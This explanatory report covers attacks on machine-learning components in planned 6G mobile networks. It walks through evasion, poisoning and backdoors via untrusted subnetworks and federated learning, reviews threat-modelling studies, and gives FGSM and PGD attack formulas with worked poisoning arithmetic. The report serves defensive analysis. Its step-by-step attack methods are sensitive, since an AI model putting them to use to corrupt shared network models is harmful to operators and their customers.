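# Attacks on AI-based mechanisms in 6G networks and the risk from untrusted subnetworks

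## 6G networks, their learned components and their subnetworks

6G is the planned sixth generation of mobile networks, and operators expect to launch the first commercial services around 2030. Its designers want trained models to take over work that mostly follows fixed rules today, such as choosing radio settings, steering traffic between cells and managing services. A *learned component* is a part of the network whose behaviour comes from a trained model.

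Learned components need data, and much of it will come from *subnetworks*, which are smaller networks in factories, vehicles and private sites. These connect to the operator's network but often belong to someone else. The owner of a subnetwork, or an intruder inside it, could make the operator's models wrong by sending false data, without breaking into the operator's equipment. The harm to service would depend mostly on which models the data reach and how quickly the network acts on their outputs.

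### The parts of a mobile network

The devices on a mobile network, which standards documents call *user equipment* (UE), include phones, cars and sensors on machines. Each device exchanges radio signals with a base station. The base stations and the software that controls them form the *radio access network* (RAN). The *core*, which sits behind the RAN, checks who the subscriber is, sets up the connection and passes the data on to the internet or to a company's own servers. *Perspectives on a 6G Architecture* (Liebhart, Shafi and colleagues, 2022) describes the 5G system in these three parts, and the core as a collection of separate software functions. The two functions that matter later are the *session management function*, which sets up and ends each device's data connection, and the *user plane function*, which carries the data.

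A fourth part, the *management system*, is separate from the other three. The operator's staff use it to configure everything else, look for faults and install updates, including new versions of models.

### Where the standard stands in late 2026

3GPP, the partnership of regional standards bodies that has specified mobile networks since 3G, publishes its work in numbered releases. *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026) explains that the 6G part of that release consists only of studies. Jain chairs the 3GPP group for services and system aspects, and Chen chaired the radio group until 2025. In a study, companies submit proposals and a 3GPP group compares them in a technical report. Nobody can build a conforming product from such a report. The first 6G specifications will come with Release 21.

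3GPP set the Release 21 schedule in June 2026. According to Lipford (2026), in *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety*, the service requirements are due by March 2027, the architecture by June 2028, the protocols by December 2028 and the final machine-readable code by March 2029. When 3GPP agreed those dates, the study of the 6G architecture was about half finished and the study of the physical radio layer about 39% finished. 3GPP finished its study of usage scenarios and requirements for 6G radio the same month. According to TelecomTV's *First 6G RAN study approved*, 3GPP can now pass that study to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency whose IMT-2030 process sets the formal requirements for 6G.

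The design of the 6G radio interface is much clearer than the place of AI in the core network. Montojo (2026), a vice president at the chip company Qualcomm, writes in *Building the 6G standard* that 3GPP has made 5G technologies the foundation of the radio interface. Operators and equipment makers still disagree, though, about how to move from 5G to 6G. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting* (2026) reports that the operators' alliance NGMN still lacks the vendor data it wants before the next 3GPP plenary, in Boston on 7–10 December. As late as October, Tomás (2026), in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses*, described 3GPP as choosing between three quite different designs for AI in the core.

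No 6G network exists to attack yet, so experimenters have to use 5G software, open radio equipment or simulations. Results about radio functions should carry over to 6G better than results about AI agents in the core, where the design is still undecided. According to Jain and Chen's slides, a 6G system must also be able to run without AI. This requirement limits the possible damage, because an operator could switch off a model that has gone wrong and keep the network running, provided somebody notices the problem.

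### Where the learned components sit

Much of the risk depends on the *closed loop*, a cycle in which the network measures, decides and acts without a person approving each step. The learned components of a mobile network run these loops at very different speeds.

| Learned component | What goes in | What it decides | Speed of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio functions, in the device or base station | Measurements of radio signals | Which beam to use, how the channel will change, where a device is | Milliseconds |
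| Near-real-time controller of the RAN | Reports from base stations on load, signal quality and throughput | Which cell serves a device, how users share capacity | 10 milliseconds to 1 second |
| Non-real-time controller of the RAN | Performance records over longer periods | Policies for the faster controller, and which models it runs | Over 1 second |
| Analytics function of the core | Reports from core functions and the management system | Forecasts and warnings, on which other functions act | Seconds, often longer |
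| Management by intents or agents | Requests, plus the state of the network | A plan of actions across many functions | Not yet fixed |

Beam management is a typical learned radio function. A base station with many antennas can concentrate its signal into a narrow beam, but trying every beam to find the best one takes time. A model can use measurements of a few beams to predict the rest. *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* (Lin, 2026) describes how 3GPP already supports this in Release 19, a 5G release, along with learned prediction of the radio channel and learned positioning. The wireless research company Ofinno reports that 3GPP's radio groups have split up the 6G work on predicting signal measurements, predicting when a device will move between cells and managing radio resources.

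Where the model runs determines what the operator can see. If it runs in the device, the raw measurements stay there and the base station receives only the output. If it runs in the base station, it uses the station's own observations and standard reports from the device. In a two-sided design, the device might compress a description of the radio channel and the base station decompress it. In all three cases, the operator relies at least partly on reports it cannot check directly. Lin always leaves the base station in control of activating a model and falling back to conventional operation. Lin also proposes that devices report how confident their models are. That would help when a model in an honest device meets unfamiliar conditions, but a malicious device could attach high confidence to a false output. Lin's framework is meant to make different vendors' equipment work together, not to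 detect false reports. There is no time for a human check here either, because a 5G *slot*, the basic unit of radio scheduling, lasts a millisecond or less, and some measurement reports must be sent within a few slots.

The controller is one level up. O-RAN is an open design for radio access networks in which parts from different suppliers connect through published interfaces. Its controller is called the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). The near-real-time RIC hosts *xApps*, applications that often contain a model and may come from yet another supplier. For example, a traffic-steering xApp uses reports of signal strength and load to move a device to a less busy cell. Many of those numbers start as measurements in the devices, so a false measurement from one device can pass through the base station and affect a decision about a whole group of cells.

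The Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) is the oldest learned component in the core. It subscribes to reports from other core functions and from the management system. One part of it trains models, and another runs them and sends the results to the functions that request them. The NWDAF issues forecasts and warnings for other functions to act on, and does not alter users' connections itself.

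Shafiei Ardestani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks*, built such a loop on open-source 5G core software with simulated devices and base stations. Their user plane function reported traffic to the NWDAF every one, three or five seconds. A model trained to recognise bots (devices under an intruder's remote control) analysed which machines were exchanging packets with each other. The session management function received the results every second and cut off any device the model had flagged. They ran the test 20 times at each reporting interval. Shorter intervals gave faster cut-offs, and the longest wait was for the model to gather enough traffic to recognise the pattern.

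Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues tested whether the loop was fast and light enough to be practical, and found that it was. They did not try to fool the model. In their design, a model fooled into flagging an innocent device would take it off the network within seconds, without human approval.

The newest layer is management by *intents*. An intent is a request that states the result wanted, such as a steady video link for a remote crane, and leaves software to work out the settings. In a 2025 working draft, 3GPP considers how the core should serve such requests from authorised devices, applications and other network functions. In *Shaping the Future of Connectivity*, Kheirkhah (2026), who leads 3GPP and AI work at the operators' trade body GSMA, describes the three designs under consideration. New agent functions inside the core could receive an intent, break it into goals, plan a series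 of actions and call the existing core functions as tools. Alternatively, the existing functions could get AI capabilities of their own. In the third design, all the AI could sit in a separate domain, with a translator between it and a conventional core that contains no AI.

*6G Progress Report* (Kheirkhah, 2026) lists 29 company proposals under the dedicated agent functions, nine under the embedded AI and only three under the separate domain, with some proposals appearing under more than one heading. These counts are not votes, and the three include one from Nokia and one from Ericsson with two operators. The separate domain is attractive for security because every action the AI requests has to pass through one point, where an operator could check it. Kheirkhah's slides also describe a control gate that every AI-driven action must pass, whichever design is chosen. 3GPP has approved some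 principles for this gate, but details remain to be resolved.

This layer has no agreed loop time. Management software today mostly works over minutes or hours, which gives a person time to review a plan first. Operators may not use that time, since the same study also covers closed loops that adjust themselves.

### Two meanings of "subnetwork"

Engineers use the word "subnetwork" for two things. One is a very small radio cell inside a single object, such as a robot, a car or an aircraft cabin, where it replaces the cables between sensors, motors and a controller. *6G-SHINE* (2025), a white paper from a project funded by the European Commission, calls these "in-X subnetworks", where X is the object containing the cell.

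The other meaning of "subnetwork" comes from the idea of a *network of networks*. Liebhart and colleagues picture many different subnetworks connected to a single 6G core. These might use Wi-Fi, satellites or ordinary cellular radio, and each might be public or private. In this sense, a subnetwork can be anything from a personal network around one user to a satellite fleet.

The first meaning concerns size and the second how networks fit together. Neither specifies who owns the subnetwork, which is what matters for attacks on models. An operator could run its own satellite subnetwork and trust it entirely, while a short-range cell in a hired robot might belong to a company the operator has never dealt with. It is therefore most useful here to define "subnetwork" broadly enough to cover both meanings, as a smaller network that connects to a wider 6G network and may have a different owner.

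### Trusted, partly untrusted and untrusted domains

A *trust domain* is a set of equipment and software that one party controls and whose parts rely on each other. An operator's own core is normally a *trusted domain* for that operator, so the session management function treats reports from the user plane function as true. An *untrusted domain* is one that the operator does not trust in this way, such as the open internet. The operator carries internet traffic but would not let an unknown server there help train a model.

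The *partly untrusted domain* lies in between. The operator has authenticated it and allows it to contribute data or model updates, but cannot verify that it is honest. A digital signature on a measurement proves which site sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but the signature is still valid if the site's own software fabricated the measurement. According to some threat analyses, such domains are expected to join 6G networks on a massive scale.

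Take a car-parts factory. An outside company runs the private network on the site, and that network connects to a mobile operator's 6G network. Its robots contain short-range cells of their own. The contract obliges the factory to send the operator measurements of signal quality and traffic, and to take part in training a model that predicts demand across all of the operator's industrial customers. The operator knows exactly who the factory is. It has no way to look inside the robots. (The factory is invented, but each of the connections it has to the operator matches something that 3GPP or O-RAN already supports or is studying.)

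The dishonest party could be the factory's owner, an employee, a supplier who maintains the robots, or an intruder who has taken over a server on the site. The operator sees the same authenticated connection in each case.

### How the factory helps to train a shared model

The factory does not want to hand over its production data, so the operator uses *federated learning*, a method of training one shared model from updates computed by several parties that keep their own data. It proceeds in rounds:

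1. The operator sends the current model to the participating sites.
2. Each site trains its copy on local data, which changes the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output.
3. Each site sends back the changed parameters, or just the difference from the version it received.
4. The operator combines the updates into a new shared model, and the next round starts.

The standard way to combine them is a weighted average. If site $k$ trained on $n_k$ examples and ended with parameters $w_k$, and all the sites together had $N$ examples, the new model is

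$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k$$

Suppose three sites have 1,000 examples each, and each sends a value for the same parameter. Two sites send 0.20 and 0.24, and the factory sends 0.80. The average is about 0.41, well away from the two honest values. If the factory also reports that it trained on 8,000 examples, its weight rises from a third to four fifths, and the average becomes about 0.68. In the basic scheme, the operator relies entirely on the factory's own report for that count.

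An operator can improve on a plain average with *robust aggregation*, which combines the updates by a rule meant to limit the influence of dishonest ones. One such rule takes the median of each parameter, which in this case would be 0.24. But honest sites also differ from one another. A factory full of moving metal has unusual radio conditions, so a correct update from it may look odd. The operator cannot check whether an odd update is honest by inspecting the training data, because the method is designed to keep that data at the sites.

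3GPP's architecture study is considering federated learning across domains, an option backed by ten company proposals in Kheirkhah's progress report. It is also considering letting the core use AI from outside applications that it describes as "trusted". Samsung Research's *AI in 6G network Service and System Aspect* describes a more conventional route under study in Release 20, which is to send training data collected by devices to a server inside or outside the 3GPP system. The 5G core would carry this data as ordinary user traffic, without interpreting the contents, and there is no unified mechanism for collecting data across domains. Samsung Research treats this as an engineering obstacle, but it also means that an operator has no single place to check what arrives.

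### Kinds of attack

An *evasion attack* changes the input of a trained model, but not the model itself, so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, a robot could report a weak signal where the signal is strong, causing an xApp to move the robot to another cell.

A *poisoning attack* corrupts the model itself during training. In *data poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the training data. In 2022, Liebhart and colleagues listed data poisoning among the risks to an automated 6G network. In *model poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the update that a site submits in federated learning. An attacker who writes the update directly can choose any parameters, including ones that no set of training data would produce.

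A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A demand-forecasting model with a backdoor might be accurate until a particular traffic pattern occurs, and then predict that a busy area will be empty. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss the backdoor because their data is unlikely to contain that pattern.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box attacker* knows the model's internals, such as its parameters. A *black-box attacker* can only observe the model's behaviour or send it queries. The factory, though an outside company, would be a white-box attacker against the shared demand model, because federated learning sends it a complete copy of that model in every round. It would have only black-box access to the operator's xApps.

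All of these are attacks *on* AI. An *AI-enabled attack* is one in which the attacker uses AI as a tool, whatever the target. Using a language model to find a bug in the factory's router is an AI-enabled attack, even if there is no learned component near the router. A technician who wraps a sensor in foil to mislead a model attacks AI without using any. An attack would be both if the factory trained a model to generate false measurements that look natural and still push the operator's xApp into the wrong choice. An alarming figure about "AI attacks on networks" may count either kind, and the difference matters because better tools for attackers would be a problem for operators even if 6G had no learned components.

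### Where a dishonest factory could reach a model

The factory has six points of contact with the operator's learned components:

1. Its robots report radio measurements, which feed the models in the base station and the xApps in the RIC. False reports are an evasion attack. If the operator stores the reports and later trains on them, they become data poisoning as well.
2. Its on-site user plane function reports traffic to the NWDAF. Here false figures could hide a robot that is misbehaving, or exaggerate the site's demand so that it gets more capacity than it needs.
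3. Its devices collect training data for radio models and send them to a training server. This is the plainest opening for data poisoning.
4. It submits updates to the shared demand model, with a count of the examples behind them. Both can be false, and a false update can carry a backdoor.
5. Its devices report whether the models they use are still valid and performing well. Lies at this point corrupt the operator's monitoring instead of a model's input. They could keep a bad model in service or force a good one back to conventional operation.
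6. It sends intents. A request with misleading or malicious content is an evasion attack on whatever agent interprets it.

Each of these would spread damage to a different extent. A false measurement mainly spoils decisions about the factory, and perhaps about neighbours who share its cells, and the effect fades once accurate reports resume. A harmful intent could in principle affect any function that the agent has permission to use, so its reach depends on the control gate. The operator sends the shared model to every industrial customer in the scheme. If the factory's update gets through, the error reaches sites that have no connection with the factory, and it stays there until later rounds of training remove it or somebody replaces the model.

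## What threat analyses say about untrusted subnetworks

Engineers usually write a threat analysis before they build a system, listing what an attacker might want, where the attacker could get in and which protections would help. Much of the argument that 6G subnetworks are a security risk is based on these analyses.

In *Security and trust in the 6G era* (2021), Ziegler, Schneider and colleagues at Nokia described a network whose software runs on a mixture of public and private clouds with many owners. They expected the mixture to include the computers inside millions of specialised subnetworks, as well as billions of devices and sensors. These would form untrusted domains "on a massive scale". Their diagram of 6G threats also includes attacks against AI mechanisms.

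This is a vision paper and contains no experiment. The "millions" are a forecast of what people will install in the 2030s. The danger that Ziegler and colleagues connect with subnetworks is fairly narrow. They warn that attackers could take over authentication and identities, so that a stranger's equipment passes for a legitimate member. Better authentication would help against that, but it would not stop a factory from signing in under its own name and reporting false measurements. Attacks on AI are a separate item in the diagram, and the accompanying text is mainly about attackers using AI to make their attacks more sophisticated. The paper also recommends federated learning to protect privacy, although this gives every participant a chance to alter the shared model.

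Hexa-X-II, a European project on the overall design of 6G, came closer to the problem. *Security, Privacy and System-Level Resillience of 6G End-to-End System* (Porambage, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) summarises the project's security work. It names three trends that make the system more complex and bring new threats: building 6G as a network of networks, running it across many clouds, and splitting up the radio access network. The proposed remedies are formal proofs of security and confidential computing and networking. These could help to show that a subnetwork runs the software it is supposed to run, but they would not detect physical interference with its sensors, such as wrapping one in foil.

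Porambage and colleagues discuss poisoning separately, under the trustworthiness of AI. An attacker who takes part in federated learning could push the model away from its best settings or towards settings the attacker chooses. Researchers have proposed defences such as looking for abnormal updates and limiting the size of each update. The project found these hard to use when participants also want privacy. This is probably because many defences depend on examining individual updates, which many privacy methods hide or add noise to.

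*Perspectives on 6G Architectures* (2024) suggests that subnetworks may be less resistant to attack than the main core, because they could admit devices with malicious identities. The industry association 6G-IA (2026) expects decentralisation, built-in AI and the variety of devices to create bigger trust problems than 5G had. Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026) says that an advisory council to the US communications regulator warned of risks from AI, software and cloud infrastructure. These warnings are all based on much the same plans for 6G, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the danger is serious.

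### The argument in four premises

The papers name the ingredients of the threat but mostly leave the argument that connects them implicit. It has four premises:

1. Learned components control service.
2. Their inputs or training data cross the boundaries between domains.
3. An attacker can control a domain that contributes data or updates.
4. The harm outruns the operator's ability to detect it and recover.

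If all four are true of the same network, partly untrusted subnetworks are a serious threat to its service.

An AI model controls service only if the network acts on its output and nothing stops a bad decision first. This is true of an xApp that moves devices between cells within a second, but not of a demand forecast that an engineer reads before ordering equipment. 3GPP requires that 6G be able to run without AI, but this helps only if the operator has kept the conventional software ready.

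To put others at risk, data that cross a boundary must also influence decisions about those others. A factory whose false reports degrade only its own connection harms only itself. Federated learning across domains, which 3GPP is still considering, would clearly meet this condition.

The attacker needs enough influence over the data, and a foothold in one subnetwork may not provide it. Suppose a shared model is a plain average of values from 1,000 equally weighted sites. To move one parameter by 0.1, a single dishonest site would have to shift the value it sends by about 100, which even a crude check would catch. If the average covered only three sites, a shift of 0.3 would be enough. The attacker also needs a reason to choose this method over a simpler one, such as jamming the radio signal.

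An evasion attack can cause damage only while it is under way. To recover from poisoning, the operator needs an older copy of the model that is known to be clean. To detect either attack, the operator needs something to compare the false data with, such as measurements from a neighbouring cell that the attacker does not control.

The four premises are not really independent. An operator that lets models make more decisions, more quickly, also leaves its staff less time to notice a mistake, so the premises about control and speed tend to be true together. If each premise is 70% likely, the probability of the whole argument is therefore higher than the roughly 24% that comes from multiplying the four.

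Threat analyses mainly help assess the two middle premises, because an analyst can trace data paths and possible attackers on a diagram. Researchers need simulations and testbeds to measure how wrong a model's outputs become and for how long.

### STRIDE and public safety networks

*STRIDE* is a method for finding threats that Microsoft originally developed for operating systems and services. The analyst goes through a system part by part and considers whether each of six kinds of attack could happen there. Their initials form the name. The examples here use the invented car-parts factory.

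| Category | What the attacker does | Example at the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | A stranger's device joins the network with a robot's stolen credentials |
| Tampering | Changes data or software | An intruder alters traffic figures on their way to the operator |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | The site denies having sent a harmful model update |
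| Information disclosure | Exposes data to people who should not have it | Someone works out another site's production volumes from the shared model |
| Denial of service | Makes a service unavailable | Infected machines flood the local cell with connection requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers that the attacker should not have | A misleading intent makes an agent change settings outside the factory's contract |

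In *Subnetworks Under Attack*, Hafner, Jung and colleagues (2025) used STRIDE to analyse threats to 6G subnetworks for public safety. They expect 6G to contain autonomous parts that form subnetworks dynamically, as a particular use requires. Based on this analysis, they propose countermeasures and set out requirements for maintaining the network's integrity across interconnected subnetworks. Integrity is harder to maintain when subnetworks form dynamically, because a new subnetwork has no record of honest behaviour for an operator to check.

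In *Cybersecurity for tactical 6G networks*, Suomalainen, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) at the Finnish research centre VTT and Aalto University analysed and scored the threats to "tactical bubbles", which closely resemble these subnetworks. Tactical bubbles are small private networks that police or rescue crews bring to an emergency by car, boat or drone. A bubble may have to connect to another authority's or a private company's network to get enough coverage or capacity. Suomalainen and colleagues point out that this forces it to trust outsiders. They also warn that an authorised device with a compromised sensor could feed the crews false information.

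This analysis sorts 20 threats into the STRIDE categories based on judgement. It puts AI poisoning under tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, but connections to outside networks under only the last two. So it, too, treats outside networks and corrupted models as separate problems, and it gives no separate score to attacks that corrupt models through outside networks.

STRIDE does not fit that route very well. The factory invents a measurement under its real identity, so this is not spoofing. Tampering is the nearest category, but the usual protection against it, a digital signature, does not help here. An analyst could apply the standard protection for each of the six categories and still have no defence against a dishonest contributor.

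Suomalainen and colleagues got the scores from a panel of 11 specialists in network technology, cybersecurity and business, all from one research consortium. The specialists imagined a crew fighting a wildfire and listed what could go wrong. They then scored selected threats from 1 to 5. In a third round, they saw the panel's average scores and could revise their own. The organisers stopped there, before the panel had reached full agreement.

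| Threat | Difficulty of detecting it | Difficulty of carrying it out | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poisoning | 4.14 | 3.86 | 4.14 |
| Evasion of an AI threat detector | 4.14 | 3.57 | 4.14 |
| Misconfiguration and insider attacks | 4.00 | 2.29 | 4.14 |
| Denial of service | 1.86 | 2.43 | 3.57 |

The panel considered AI poisoning harder to carry out than any other threat it scored for difficulty. Misconfiguration and insider attacks got the same impact score as poisoning and were almost as hard to detect, but the panel thought they were much easier to carry out. An attacker with a helper among the operator's staff would therefore have little reason to use poisoning. A dishonest factory usually has no such helper, but it does have permission to send data.

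These scores are rough. Nearly all the averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered most of the questions in the final round. With seven people, one person moving one step on the scale changes an average by 0.14. The difficulty scores for poisoning and evasion differ by about twice that.

Suomalainen and colleagues also rated each threat themselves with a second method, *DREAD*, which uses five scores from 0 to 10. They gave poisoning 7 for damage and 7 for the number of users affected, but only 2 for how reliably an attacker could repeat it and 1 for how easy it is to exploit. They also gave it 1 for discoverability, which in their version means that a victim would find it very hard to detect. The plain average of the five scores is 3.6 for poisoning and 6.6 for denial of service. But stealth lowers an attack's average, even though it doesn't make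 the attack less worrying. Without discoverability, the averages are 4.25 and 6.25, so denial of service still scores higher, but by 2 points instead of 3.

Such scores cannot be used to calculate how likely an attack is. Suomalainen and colleagues acknowledge that no public statistics exist on attacks against public safety networks, so they could only speculate about who would attack. They doubt that criminals would gain much from a bubble, because it exists only briefly and crews can quickly set up a clean replacement. That reasoning does not apply to a factory, which may be connected for years. The impact scores are also opinions, based on a hypothetical fire, and a score of 4.14 cannot be converted into a number of lost calls.

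The analysis is much better evidence that a control is missing. It recommends that operators counter poisoned training data by controlling access to data sources and cleaning the data. Access control blocks outsiders but doesn't stop an authorised contributor from supplying poisoned data. In a partly untrusted domain, the defence therefore depends almost entirely on cleaning the data, which requires the operator to know what honest data from that site would look like.

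### Ranking attacks by feasibility

Defending against every entry on a long list of threats would be expensive. Sanon, Sant and Schotten, in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, a paper for the 2025 BalkanCom conference, put the cost of developing a *robust model*, one that keeps working under attack, at 100 to 1,000 times that of an ordinary one. Robust models also tend to be less accurate on honest inputs. Sanon and colleagues therefore sorted 13 published attack methods into four groups, which they took from earlier work by Raff, Benaroch and Farris on machine learning in general:

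- *Realistic* attacks have a reasonable chance of success and do measurable harm, so a robust model is worth having. There are five, including the fast gradient sign method, which needs very little computing to find a small, damaging change to an input.
- *Solvable* attacks are practical, but existing measures can stop them. One of the four relies on sending the model a long series of queries, which an operator can notice and limit.
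- *Unrealistic* attacks are unlikely unless the operator has been negligent. There are two.
- *Impractical* attacks, also two, would cost the attacker an unreasonable amount of information or computing.

The underlying principle is that risk equals the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. Sanon and colleagues illustrate it with a model that is 95% accurate when 1% of its inputs come from an attacker. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model and that attacks make no difference to the robust one. If $a$ is the ordinary model's accuracy on honest inputs and $p$ is the attacker's share of inputs, the robust model needs an accuracy $r$ of at least

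$$r = (1-p)\,a = 0.99 \times 0.95 = 0.9405$$

A robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If making the model robust lowers its accuracy by more than about one percentage point, the operator is better off accepting the attacks.

This calculation treats all errors as equally costly. Sanon and colleagues note that errors caused by an attacker can be far more damaging, as in fraud detection. If each one costs $c$ times as much as an ordinary error, the threshold becomes

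$$r = 1 - \frac{(1-p)(1-a) + pc}{1-p+pc}$$

With $c = 10$, it drops to about 86%, and a robust model can lose almost nine points of accuracy and still be worth using. The right value of $c$ depends on what the model controls. An error that slows one robot's connection for a second does little harm, while an error in a model that the operator sends to every industrial customer could do serious damage. The formula leaves out training costs, which would count against the robust model in both cases.

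The ranking is less convincing than the principle. Sanon and colleagues give a short reason for each placement but no measurements. They acknowledge that real data are lacking and that operators have deployed few models, which makes the effects of attacks hard to judge. Some of their placements also look inconsistent. They call white-box attacks the least practical kind, yet all five of their realistic attacks are white-box. They rate one method as unrealistic because the attacker needs access to the model and cannot choose which wrong answer it gives, but they rate another method with the same two limitations as realistic.

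The white-box assumption is sometimes reasonable for a subnetwork. The factory has a copy of the shared demand model but not of the operator's xApps, so the same method could be realistic against one of the operator's models and impractical against another. A single label for each method does not show this difference.

The ranking omits data poisoning, although Sanon and colleagues mention it elsewhere as a threat to mobile networks. The only entry aimed at federated learning is a black-box method that they consider solvable by *secure aggregation*, which combines the parties' updates without letting the operator see any single one. This protects the participants' privacy, but it also hides a dishonest participant's false update from the operator. Porambage and colleagues describe this conflict between privacy and robustness. The ranking is therefore of little use for assessing poisoning,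 the attack that partly untrusted subnetworks make easiest.

### Protecting where the risk justifies it

Ericsson, which also makes network equipment, takes a similar position in *Designing 6G security*, a company article from April 2026. It recommends that designers first identify what needs protection, then work out the possible threats, and then assess the likelihood and impact of each. Designers who skip these steps may leave gaps or add controls that raise the cost without improving security. The article also recommends repeating the analysis as each 3GPP release adds capabilities, since even a small change of principle can create an unforeseen risk.

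According to the article, designers draw trust boundaries around the parts of the system that can rely on each other and place protections at those boundaries, where they assume attackers will act. Under a *zero trust* approach, they assume that an intruder may already be inside, so they draw the boundaries as tightly as they can and place protections close to each asset.

On this approach, the factory's connection to the operator is an obvious place for a control because it crosses a trust boundary. The usual checks are for identity and permission, but the factory passes both. Checking whether its measurements are plausible is a different sort of control and requires data from other sources. Ericsson lists the security of AI and of large data collections among the subjects that 3GPP's security group still has to cover.

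A risk-based approach does not necessarily mean less protection. It could justify expensive defences for a model shared by hundreds of sites and none for a model that only tunes the factory's own cell. *Adversarial machine learning threat analysis and remediation* offers a method and a tool for assessing the risk to one specific use of a model at a time, rather than to AI in O-RAN as a whole. The paper also demonstrates an attack on a traffic-steering model.

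The approach's weak point is that it requires likelihoods nobody has measured. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) sets out a procedure for assigning levels of severity and likelihood, which comes from the O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind the O-RAN design. A shared procedure makes analysts' ratings easier to compare, but the ratings remain judgements until there is a record of attacks to check them against. Machine learning takes up about one page of the document's almost 50 pages of threats.

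Some priorities are justified even without that record. Slides in *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* (2024), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, advise operators to assess the risks and then start with conventional security measures. These would make it harder for an intruder to take over the factory's server, and they are worth having even if no one ever tries to poison a model. They would not help if the factory's owner is dishonest.

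Defences can also do harm, and *Towards a Security Plane for 6G Ecosystems* (2025) recommends assessing the impact of a countermeasure alongside the impact of the attack. For instance, if an operator automatically excluded any site whose model updates looked unusual, it could shut out an honest but unusual factory, and the shared model would then get worse at serving similar factories. An attacker who knew the rule could also get a competitor excluded by interfering with its radio signals until its honest updates looked suspicious.

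## What the mathematics of evasion and poisoning shows

Threat analysts have to guess how likely an attack is, but they can more easily calculate how much an attacker could affect a model. For simple models, this takes only arithmetic. The same arithmetic shows why an operator cannot protect a shared model just by discarding contributions that look unusual.

### Why small changes to an input add up

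The simplest kind of learned component multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and acts on the total. Suppose an xApp moves a robot to another cell whenever this total, the score, is above zero. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the score is

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Now suppose an attacker can change each input by at most $e$. The best choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one. Each change then adds $e\,|w_i|$ to the score, so the largest possible shift is

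$$e \sum_i |w_i|$$

With 1,000 weights of size 0.01 and $e = 0.1$, each change moves the score by 0.001, but together they move it by 1.0. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be about $0.001 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. Aligned changes are therefore about 30 times as effective as random ones of the same size.

If unaltered inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The attacker's shift of 1.0 is therefore about three standard deviations of the score, although each measurement changed by only a tenth of its own standard deviation.

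This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The shift grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each input stays the same, so a model can cope well with noisy measurements and still fail against an attacker. In one of the paper's tests, a network that read handwritten digits got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong. Training it on images with random noise left the error rate at 86–90%, while training it on attacked images cut the rate to 17.9%.

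Checking each measurement separately would give an operator little protection, because every number is within 0.1 of the true value. But the attacker needs to control most of the inputs. If the factory supplies only 50 of the 1,000, the largest shift at $e = 0.1$ is 0.05. To reach a shift of 1.0, it would have to change each of its measurements by 2.0, which is much easier to notice. Mixing measurements from many domains therefore makes evasion harder, provided the model doesn't depend heavily on any one domain.

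### FGSM and PGD

A neural network is not a weighted sum, but an attacker can treat it as one over a short distance. The *gradient* takes the place of the weights. It is a list of numbers showing how quickly the model's error rises as each input rises. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, moves every input by the full allowance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the error:

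$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct answer and $J$ for the measure of error used in training. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each number in the gradient. The attack takes one gradient calculation. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on images whose pixels run from 0 to 1, it made a simple digit classifier misread 99.9% of them, although people could still read the digits.

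*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeats this with a smaller step $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any input that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back within that distance. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curve that FGSM would overshoot.

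Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The final errors were all close together, which suggests that PGD usually finds about the worst input available to an attacker who relies on gradients. They then trained networks to do well against these worst inputs:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} J(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

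The attacker solves the inner problem and the defender the outer one. A network trained this way to read digits was still right more than 89% of the time under the strongest attacks tested, but one trained to classify small colour photographs was right only 46% of the time.

The linear argument is exact for weighted sums but only a rough guide for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. Whether the attack works doesn't depend on that explanation and can be tested by running the altered input through the model.

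Both methods need the gradient, so the factory could use them directly on its copy of the shared demand model. To attack the operator's xApps, it would need an indirect method described by Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in 6G Network-Assisted IoT Systems*. It would train an imitation of the target, alter inputs to fool the imitation, and hope that they also fool the original. This often works, but less reliably than a direct attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues made altered images for one network and tried them on another, the error rate was 19.6% in one direction and 40.9% in the other. If the attacker works over the air, the radio channel also distorts the signal before it reaches the model, so simulations of attacks on radio functions have to include this distortion.

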